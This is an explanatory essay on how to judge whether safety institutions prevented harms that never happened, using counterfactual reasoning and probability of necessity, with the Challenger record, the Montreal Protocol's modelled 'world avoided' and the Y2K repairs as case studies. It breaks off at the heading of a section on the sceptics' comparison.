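# Crediting safety institutions with harms that did not occur

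## What it takes to credit an institution with a harm that did not occur

Many institutions exist to prevent harm. Health departments vaccinate against epidemics, engineers inspect dams for cracks, and governments sign treaties to limit weapons that they hope nobody will ever use. When such an institution succeeds, the result is a non-event, meaning a harm that people feared or forecast and that did not occur. A failed safeguard leaves damage that investigators can examine, but when no harm occurs, the safeguard may have worked or there may have been no danger in the first place. It is therefore hard to say whether the absence of a catastrophe can ever show that a particular institution, treaty or weapon prevented it. Statisticians, epidemiologists and political scientists have each worked on parts of this question.

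Public arguments about harms that did not occur tend to go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to conclude that the danger was exaggerated or never real because successful precautions kept the damage small. Writers on disaster planning call this the preparedness paradox. If a health service contains an outbreak at thirty cases, nobody sees the epidemic that might have followed, and the money spent on containment starts to look like waste. The same thing happens more slowly with levees. After years without a flood, people forget the danger and build houses on land that is dry only because of the levee.

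The other mistake is to conclude that the safeguards must have worked, because nothing went wrong. NASA officials made it before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, after 24 successful shuttle flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the officials who cleared each launch often accepted a known weakness because earlier shuttles had flown with it and come back. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

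*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short blog essay, takes this reasoning to its limit with two imagined civilisations. One watches for asteroids and deflects those it finds, and the other spends nothing on defence. As long as no asteroid arrives, people in the careless civilisation count their policy a success, and if one does, nobody is left to count it a failure. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave an observer. Besides surviving, the careful civilisation has some evidence about how dangerous its sky is, because its astronomers keep a list of the asteroids they turned aside.

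Both mistakes come from judging the institution by the outcome alone. The claim that a treaty prevented a war implies that there would have been a war without it, and the claim that the treaty was pointless implies that there would have been peace anyway. Both claims are counterfactual because they compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. No archive records that alternative, so somebody has to construct it, and most of the serious disagreement is about how.

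### Two ways to supply the missing world

James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) argues that where experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to test a causal claim. An analyst who thinks that C caused E can imagine the same case without C and argue about whether E would still have happened, or find real cases that are similar but lack C and check how often E happened there. Fearon treats these as two answers to the same statistical problem, which is that a single case gives the analyst nothing to compare it with. Both methods add cases, either imagined or real.

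Arguing about an imagined case relies on general principles that have some support of their own, and on detailed knowledge of the history. Fearon's main illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, had argued that an important cause of the war was the "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief in Europe before 1914 that whoever struck first would gain an enormous advantage. He reasoned that rational statesmen who understood the real strength of the defence would have felt less pressure to mobilise first in July 1914, and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would in all likelihood have stayed small. This argument uses no frequencies. Its strength depends on its principles and facts, and the worry is that nobody can know with much confidence what would have happened.

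Scott Sagan's reply to Van Evera shows how to criticise such an argument well. Sagan held that the great powers had chosen offensive plans partly to protect their allies. Without those plans, they might have been unable to make credible threats on their allies' behalf, which could have brought on other wars. Fearon used the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability" for the requirement at stake, which is that the supposed change must be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. He expected small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this requirement more easily than big ones such as nationalism. This makes it harder to defend claims about large institutions. It is fairly easy to imagine one inspection not taking place, but removing a treaty that most of the world has signed would also remove laws, budgets and diplomatic habits.

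Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, defends the counterfactual method and has used it himself, but he acknowledges how easily it goes wrong. If Richard Nixon had won the American election of 1960, he might well have answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike. He might equally have sent American forces into the faltering Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier, leaving no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Long scenarios are also weak because the probabilities of their steps multiply. Five steps that each have an even chance of following from the last give a combined probability of about 3%, and eight steps give well under 1%. Claims on behalf of institutions often rely on such a chain, for example that without the agency the fault would have gone unnoticed, then spread, and then the backup would have failed too.

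People's judgments about what might have happened are also unreliable. Once they know how something turned out, they struggle to recall that they were ever unsure, so a peaceful outcome comes to look inevitable. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Detailed alternatives have the opposite effect. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been. Some experts got only the question, some also got three junctures at which events might have turned, and some got the junctures with arguments for the plausibility of each. The more detail the experts had, the more open they judged the outcome to have been. In another experiment, the two researchers asked when a peaceful ending became inevitable and when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same question, yet the experts saw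 substantially more room for a different ending when asked about the violent ones. Whoever writes the scenario therefore has some control over how large a disaster the institution appears to have averted.

Analysts can instead compare how often the harm occurs in real countries with and without the institution. A lower rate in the countries that have it is the evidence for crediting the institution, and with enough cases an analyst can also work out how precise the estimate is, which is impossible with an imagined case. The main danger is a confounder, another cause that is present alongside the institution and could itself explain the outcome. For example, countries with a strict aviation regulator may also have airlines that can afford newer aircraft. Fearon showed that this method also depends on a counterfactual. To attribute the difference between the two groups to the institution, an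 analyst has to believe that if some of these countries had been in the other group, the remaining causes would not have differed systematically. Random assignment ensures this, within the limits of chance, but nobody assigns treaties at random.

Fearon advised researchers to choose between the two methods by the kind of risk they were willing to take. He also observed that some counterfactuals need no statistics, since we can tell without a regression that a bullet through the heart killed the victim. For some non-events, such as the absence of a major-power war since 1945, history offers few comparable cases, so researchers have to rely heavily on arguments about an imagined world.

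### What one quiet period is worth

Either method estimates the baseline risk, p0, which is the chance of the harm over a stated period without the institution. Let p1 be the chance of the harm over the same period with the institution in place. Public debate usually treats two separate questions as one. The first is whether the institution lowers the risk as its defenders claim, and the second is whether, if it does, it is the reason the harm did not occur this time.

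To take up whether it works, set two hypotheses against each other. On one, the institution works as claimed and the risk was p1. On the other, it makes no difference and the risk was p0 all along. The probability of a quiet period was 1 − p1 if the institution works and 1 − p0 if it does not. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed outcome is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

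Likelihood ratio of a non-event = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

How much evidence a non-event provides depends mostly on how likely the harm was without the institution. Suppose the risk is 10% without the institution and 2% with it. A period without harm is then 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, times as likely if the institution works as if it doesn't. Someone who gave the institution a 50% chance of working should raise that to 52% after such a period. Even a perfect institution would only bring the ratio to 1/0.90, or 1.11. If the risk is instead 95% without the institution and 5% with it, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the same 50% rises to 95%.

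In the example with the low baseline, a disaster would have been much more informative than a quiet period. Its probability was 10% if the institution makes no difference and 2% if it works, so a disaster would have counted five to one against the institution. About nineteen quiet periods, each favoring the institution by 1.09 to one, would be needed to cancel that.

Judging whether the institution is the reason nothing happened requires a different quantity. In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000) define the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here the effect is the absence of harm, so the probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would have occurred without the institution, given that the institution existed and the harm did not occur.

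A count of imaginary histories gives the formula. Picture a hundred histories that look alike beforehand, with the 10% and 2% risks from above. Without the institution, harm strikes in ten of them. With it, harm strikes in two, and if the institution never causes the harm itself, those two are among the original ten. Ninety-eight histories end quietly. In eight of the ninety-eight the institution made the difference, and the other ninety would have been quiet anyway. An observer who knows only that nothing happened could be in any of the ninety-eight, so the chance that the institution was necessary is 8/98, or about 8%. Written generally:

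Probability of necessity = (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

This equals 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio), so the two rise and fall together. With risks of 95% and 5%, it is 90/95, or about 95%.

The first four rows below describe institutions that each cut the risk by four fifths. The last is the 95% and 5% example.

| Risk without the institution (p0) | Risk with it (p1) | Likelihood ratio of a non-event | Probability of necessity |
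|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.09 | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 90% | 18% | 8.2 | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |

An institution can cut a risk by four fifths and still probably not be the reason the harm did not occur. When judges must decide whether an exposure caused a plaintiff's illness, they have often asked whether it more than doubled the risk, because a ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half. By the same test, an institution gets credit for a harm that did not occur only if that outcome was more than twice as probable with the institution as without it. Since no probability exceeds 1, the institution can pass this test only if the harm would have been more likely than not without it.

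All this assumes that the institution never causes the harm it exists to prevent, but some do. An early-warning system, for example, can raise a false alarm that provokes an attack. Suppose that in the hundred histories the institution averts all ten of the original disasters but causes two new ones in otherwise quiet histories. The risk still falls from 10% to 2%, so comparing the rates could not reveal the change. But the institution has now made the difference in ten of the ninety-eight quiet histories, or 10.2% instead of 8.2%. The formula is exact only when the institution never causes the harm, and otherwise it gives a lower bound. Tian and Pearl also derive an upper bound, which in this example is p0/(1 − p1), or the same 10.2%. With a baseline this low, no theory of how the institution works can raise its credit by much. Wang and Miao (2025) note that even a randomised experiment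 yields only bounds unless one can make an assumption such as that the institution never causes the harm. An experimenter can measure how often the harm occurs with and without the institution, but cannot observe the same history under both conditions.

Confounders are a more serious problem because they bias the estimate of p0 itself. Suppose an analyst takes the 10% from countries that lack the institution, but the countries that adopted it were calmer and would have faced only a 4% risk without it. The true probability of necessity is then 2/98, or about 2%, a quarter of what the analyst reports. In the extreme case, something else was already enough to keep the peace (overdetermination), and the institution deserves no credit even if it would also have been enough.

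Scholars also disagree about how specific p0 should be. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark objected to the courts' use of general rates because such rates leave out what is particular to the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl answer that the probability of necessity would be 0 or 1 if one took account of every relevant detail, and they recommend using the most specific features for which reliable data exist. Their approach suits non-events well. The general rate of dam failures gives one baseline, but if engineers found and repaired a deep crack a week before a flood, the baseline is far higher and may be a better guide to whether the inspectors saved the town.

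### Long clean records

Many periods without the harm are stronger evidence than one. If the 10% and 2% are yearly risks and thirty-five years pass without the harm, each year independent of the others, the likelihood ratio for the whole period is nearly 20. The probability of necessity is about 95%, because at 10% a year the chance of thirty-five years without the harm is only 2.5%. A baseline risk is therefore hard to interpret without the period it covers. However, few institutions have such a record against a known baseline, and years under a treaty are seldom independent, since the same governments and disputes carry over from one year to the next.

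When nobody knows the baseline, a clean record can still put an upper bound on the remaining risk. Under the usual method, the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n after n independent trials without the event. This bound is the risk p at which a run of n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening. That chance is (1 − p)^n, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, from new keyhole operations. They recommend it for runs of more than thirty patients. A surgeon with fifty clean operations can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 6%.

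*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a well-known example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The report therefore does not establish that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. Even with the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time. Lowering the bound to the old agent's rate would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

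The bound also differs from a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues start from the assumption that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, give that assumption the weight of 28 patients, and then add the 167 clean cases. Their estimate of the next patient's risk is 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the bound. They also warn that using such a bound can overstate risk in one calculation and understate it in another. Smith, one of the co-authors, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, whereas a best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%.

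Suppose a safety agency was founded after thirty years without the harm it was meant to prevent. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 10% a year, but a risk of 0.1% a year would also be expected to produce thirty years without harm. An advocate who adopts 10% as the baseline will therefore greatly overstate what the agency achieved afterwards. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related criticism that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, and that comparisons between interventions based on them can be incoherent.

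The shuttle programme shows that a clean record may settle little. Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it near 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights could not decide between the two estimates, because that record was only 1.27 times more probable on the managers' figure than on the engineers'. The record could not rule out a far higher risk either, since the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss per flight was about 3/24, or 12.5% (the exact calculation gives just under 12%).

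*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA analysts later combined thirty years of flight experience with the programme's current risk model to calculate the risk of losing crew and vehicle at milestones from the first flight onward. According to a news report reposted on the website collectSPACE, such a study by the shuttle safety office in Houston put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger. If those figures are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 7%. The programme had been lucky, and the officials who cleared the launches had taken its record as evidence of safety.

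### Value beforehand and credit afterwards

An institution that earns little credit for a quiet period may still have been an excellent investment, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though it makes no difference on a journey without a crash. The institution's value beforehand is the expected harm it removes, which is p0 − p1 multiplied by the size of the harm. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the institution lowers the chance of one from 10% to 2%, the institution is worth $8 billion before anyone knows how the period will go. Once the period has ended quietly, the chance that the institution prevented a disaster is 8%.

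Problems arise when people confuse the credit an institution earns for a quiet year with how much it reduces risk. A legislature that funded safety bodies according to the harms they could show they had prevented would give little to those that guard against rare disasters, because credit for preventing a rare disaster is almost always near zero. In the first row of the table, it is 0.8% for a body that removes four fifths of the danger. Officials who defend a budget by announcing that they prevented a catastrophe make the opposite error, and they also make their own task harder. To justify the money, they need evidence that the risk would be p0 without them and is p1 with them. They do not need to show that they prevented a disaster in this particular year.

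The gap between the value of safety institutions and the credit they can be given is widest when there are many of them. A government that runs a hundred, each reducing the risk of a different disaster from 10% to 2%, can expect two disasters in a period when it would otherwise have expected ten. It will have prevented about eight, but nobody will be able to tell which ones from the absence of disasters alone.

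## The ozone treaty: a model of the world without it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended production of the chemicals that were doing most to destroy the ozone layer, and many people call it the most successful environmental treaty ever. Researchers have no second Earth without the treaty to compare with ours, so they have to use the first of Fearon's two methods and argue about an imagined case. But many of the general principles here are laws of chemistry and physics, so a computer can calculate much of what would have happened without the treaty.

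### How CFCs destroy ozone, and what the treaty required

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam from the 1930s onward. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

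The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs deplete ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every southern spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon led expeditions in 1986 and 1987 that explained it, according to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists. Clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere at around −78°C, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from CFCs into forms that destroy ozone.

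Governments adopted the treaty in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It first required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. Developing countries that used small amounts had ten more years to comply. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, to keep factories from moving there. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help developing countries with the cost. Under the revised terms, developed countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

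A rough calculation for CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, shows that the revisions mattered a great deal. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the air on average. The atmosphere held around 6 million tonnes of it at the peak in the 1990s, so natural processes were destroying about 105,000 tonnes a year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Emissions had to fall by about 70% before the amount in the air would stop growing, so the 50% cut in the original treaty would not have been enough.

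### The simulated world

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. They assumed that production would grow by 3% a year, a nearly tenfold increase between 1988 and 2065. They then fed the resulting chlorine into a model that calculates sunlight, chemistry and air movement together, because each affects the others. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools it. The cooling alters the winds that carry ozone around the globe and makes the cloud reactions behind the Antarctic hole more likely.

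In the simulation, the world has lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses, which in reality are seasonal, last all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years, because a strengthening upward flow of air cools the region until cloud reactions like those over Antarctica begin there too. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

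*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) later extended the calculation to plants and the climate by combining a similar unregulated future with a model of how ultraviolet light damages plants. It estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, leaving an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air and adding 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their direct warming would be additional. The ranges are wide because the effect of ultraviolet light on plant growth is uncertain, which makes this part of the argument less secure than the ozone chemistry.

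### How well the physics has held up

Laboratory measurements of reaction speeds support the chemistry in these models, as do measurements in the atmosphere. In 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole and recorded ozone dropping where chlorine monoxide, the compound that chlorine forms when it attacks ozone, rose sharply.

The treaty then allowed the reverse test, since ozone should recover if CFCs decline. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared. But one small hole does not prove much, because temperature and winds change ozone levels from year to year, and greenhouse gases also affect them.

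Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated these causes with a method that climate scientists developed to detect human influence on global temperature. They simulated the different patterns that falling CFCs, rising greenhouse gases and natural variability would leave in Antarctic ozone by month and height, then looked for those patterns in the observations. The observed pattern came mainly from the decline in ozone-depleting substances, and they had 95% confidence that natural variability alone was unlikely to have produced it. According to MIT News, earlier researchers had seen signs of recovery, but this was the first study to tie it to the decline in these chemicals with such high statistical confidence.

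This supports the claim that ozone responds to CFCs as the models predict, so the prediction of what more CFCs would have done to the ozone layer is unusually well tested for a counterfactual. Confidence should still fall as the simulation moves away from observed conditions. No one has seen ozone collapse over the tropics, so the exact date of 2058 deserves much less trust than the prediction that far more chlorine would have destroyed far more ozone.

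The model is also evidence against the claim that the scare was overblown. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as an exaggerated forecast of a disaster that never came. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, because the warnings were about what would happen if emissions continued, and they did not continue. Some of the harm did occur, as a hole has opened over Antarctica every spring for decades. If anything, the early models understated the danger, since they left out the cloud reactions and failed to predict the hole. A sceptic's one fair objection is that the 67% figure rests on a political assumption that governments would have allowed production to grow for almost eighty years while the ozone layer disappeared.

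### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Newman and colleagues modelled a world with no regulation, which is different from a world with no treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in the 1970s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if they acted alone. Estimating CFC production without the treaty means predicting political decisions, which can't be done from chemistry.

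Some economists, including Scott Barrett in 1994, have argued that the Montreal Protocol changed very little. On their theory, countries accept only terms that suit them, because they can refuse to join a treaty or leave it later. Cooperation would achieve the most where each country is tempted to let others pay for the cuts, but few countries will sign in those cases. If many sign, the cuts must have been cheap relative to their benefits, so those countries would have made most of them without a treaty.

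Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested the idea on the emissions cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. Theory predicts that if each government did what was best for itself, given what the others were doing, cuts would rise with national income in nearly a straight line. Murdoch and Sandler found that pattern after allowing for differences such as political freedom. The timing also seemed to count against the treaty. Between 1986 and 1989, countries that had not ratified it cut their emissions by 41% on average. Developing countries cut theirs by more than 45%, although the treaty required less of them.

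One of two critical replies, Swanson and Mason's *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002), argued that the early cuts were a response to the treaty. A developing country qualified for the ten-year delay, and later for money from the fund, only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. Governments therefore had a reason to cut before they ratified, and many waited to see what the fund would offer. This explains the cuts well in countries that were above the limit or close to it, but it cannot explain cuts in rich countries, which were not eligible.

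The second reply, Wagner's *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (2009), showed that most of the emissions figures behind the 1997 result were estimates that the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, had filled in. These estimates overstated the cuts, and the institute's method appeared to create the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

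Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended the institute's data as the information that policymakers had at the time. That may explain how governments judged one another, but it does not make the figures a good measure of what each government did. Their stronger point is that big producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes, which could distort the United Nations figures too. The 1997 result is now weak evidence that the treaty was redundant, but that does not show the treaty was necessary.

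Swanson and Mason tried to estimate how CFC production would have changed without the treaty. They used data from 29 countries for 1976 to 1988, when governments knew about the danger but had no treaty in force, to relate each country's CFC production to its income. Production per person rose with income up to about $16,000 in 1986 dollars and fell after that. When they projected this relationship forward, world production in 2050 was 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. The richest countries had stopped producing CFCs, while the poorest group's share had grown from under 20% to over 75%.

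This projection may be too low or too high. Of the 29 countries, only the United States and Canada had incomes above the turning point in 1988, so there is little evidence for the predicted decline in rich countries. Longden (2014) found no such turning point after accounting for policy effort, which suggests that growing richer would not have been enough to reduce emissions. The projection also leaves out China and any country that started production after 1988. These problems suggest that it may be too low. But it also assumes that governments would have gone on behaving as they did before 1988, when most of them had only just learned about the ozone hole. Alarm over the hole might have led to far stricter national laws. The data are also weak, because Swanson and Mason had to estimate each country's CFC production from its output of related chemicals, much as the World Resources Institute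 had done.

Even so, the projection helps show how much the ozone result depends on the 3% assumption. It implies average growth of 1.3% to 1.7% a year. At 3%, production would reach 2.8 times its 1988 level in about 2023, shortly after the simulated ozone loss reaches 17%, and about six times that level by 2050. On the slower path, production reaches 2.8 times its 1988 level only around mid-century, but the chemicals have had longer to build up. An ozone loss of at least 17% by 2050 therefore seems likely, and slower growth would have postponed the worst of the damage by decades without preventing it. With the treaty in force, WMO now expects ozone outside the polar regions to be back at its 1980 level by around 2040.

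The treaty's probability of necessity, the chance that ozone would have suffered badly without it, is the chance that emissions would have stayed high multiplied by the chance that high emissions would have destroyed the ozone. The second factor is close to 1, so nearly all the doubt is about the first, for which the evidence is a disputed regression and an extrapolation from 29 countries. It seems more likely than not that emissions would have stayed high, mainly because poorer countries had good reason to want cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. But that judgment does not have the precision of the simulation.

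### The emissions that should not have been there

Measurements published in 2018 provide some evidence of what happens when producers ignore the treaty. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. The gas was still leaking out of old foam, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink and its concentration in the air to fall faster. Montzka and colleagues, who included scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found instead that the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

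They had three reasons to suspect new emissions. The first was the slowdown itself. The second was that the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as a new source in the north would cause. The third was that after 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia in the air that reached the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii each autumn. Those other gases had already varied together for years.

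A simple model put the increase in CFC-11 emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the winds might account for up to half of that. Leaks from old products were an unlikely source, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years. Emissions from demolished buildings should have risen first in rich countries, where most of the foam was, yet American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

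*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to China. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, at least 40% to 60% of the global rise came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

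According to NOAA, emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, returning to their pre-2012 level. A NOAA (2021) fact sheet concludes that this drop avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

The episode is limited evidence about the political counterfactual. Some manufacturers still found it worth breaking the law to use CFC-11 decades after substitutes became available, so it is hard to believe that the market would have abandoned the chemical by itself. However, Barrett's argument was about what governments would do, and the Chinese government might have had its own reasons to close the plants. The extra 13,000 tonnes was also small, about 4% of the 1980s peak.

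The treaty's monitoring had mixed results. Countries report their own production, and those reports showed no problem. Scientists with long-running measurements found the breach and published it about five years after it began. Governments could then point to a specific rule that was being broken, and enforcement followed within months. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the crackdown. How much of China's decision to crack down was due to the treaty and how much to bad publicity is a matter of judgment, because there is no counterfactual.

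The measurements also have gaps. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall in emissions by 2019, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The rest probably came from somewhere the monitoring stations do not cover, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline*. The treaty's parties have started to extend the network to important regions it misses (University of Bristol, 2021).

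## The year 2000 computer bug: comparing those who prepared with those who did not

The year 2000 bug, often called Y2K, was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. Governments and companies spent an estimated $200 billion or more on repairs before 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong on the day, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. In the ozone case, scientists could use chemistry to work out most of what would have happened without action, but no such laws predict what unrepaired payroll software would have done to a country. Sceptics therefore used Fearon's other method and looked at real countries and firms that had done little. These seemed to fare about as well as everyone else, so the sceptics concluded that most of the money had been wasted. The strength of their argument depends on whether they are denying that the fault was real,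 that repairs prevented serious harm, or that the last part of the spending achieved anything.

### The fault, the fears and the bill

From the 1950s onward, programmers commonly stored a year as its last two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Memory was expensive, and they expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, but many stayed in use. On 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 00 and might treat it as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1940 would then subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40.

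In the Commerce Department study *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) explained why such a simple error cost so much to remove. Correcting a date was usually easy, but finding it could mean searching millions of lines of code, and engineers then had to retest everything because repairs introduced new errors. The railway company Union Pacific estimated that converting 12 million lines would take 100 people a year. Embedded chips, the processors inside pumps, traffic lights and factory equipment, were even harder to deal with because nobody knew how many of them kept track of the date.

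The worst fears were about these chips. If power, telephone and water systems failed together, each failure could cause others. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported forecasts by the Gartner Group, a consulting firm, that at least two-thirds of companies in China, Russia and several poorer Asian countries would suffer a business-critical failure, as would half of companies in Japan and 15% in the United States. But by November 1999, Brown and Campbell expected no more than a brief effect on American growth.

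Estimates of the cost vary widely because organisations never agreed on what to count. Brown and Campbell used several earlier estimates to reach about $100 billion for the United States, or $365 a person. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's work on the problem, told the Office of International Information Programs (2000), in *What Happened to Y2K?*, that this was probably close to half of what the world had spent, which is the source of the $200 billion world figure. He described earlier forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion as "pretty much guesses". The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists other estimates. International Data Corporation, a research company, estimated $320 billion worldwide and $134 billion in the United States, Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States alone, and a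 *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion worldwide. The firmest figure is for the US federal government's own spending, about $8.5 billion.

In Australia the official estimate of the cost was A$12 billion. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, suspected this was too high, since the national government had been more thorough than most and had allotted only A$530 million to its own systems. All these totals also include new equipment that organisations would have bought within a few years anyway, so the bug itself cost less than the totals.

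### What went wrong

Failures began years before 2000, whenever a computer had to handle a year beyond 1999. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led teams of consultants on the repairs, collected many of them in a talk quoted in the blog post *Y2K*. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Winona, Minnesota, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was recorded as 88. One insurer sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In December 1999 card terminals in British shops, which looked four working days ahead, began rejecting valid credit cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. In surveys before 2000, over 70% of companies reported a fault of this kind, and the public did not know about nearly all of these faults.

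More failures followed at the rollover. A ground station that processed American spy satellite data failed at midnight Greenwich time for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched repair. According to the Senate committee, $50 million in payments by Medicare, the American health programme for older people, arrived a day late. Seven of the eight dispatch servers used by the Navajo Nation police stopped working, and officers ran the system by hand until 19 January. A court computer in Bari, Italy, erased its 1999 data. More than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions in finance, personnel or production systems.

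The committee could not verify every incident or be sure that the date change caused it. It also thought that many failures went unreported because nobody had a reason to publicise them. Thirty-two countries, including Germany, Britain and Australia, told the official international website that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) describes a conference in late January 2000 where programme managers compared their experiences. They estimated that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service, and 4% interrupted one significantly.

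These records settle whether the fault was real, but they are much weaker evidence of how bad things would have been without repairs, because most of the important systems had already been repaired.

### The sceptics' comparison

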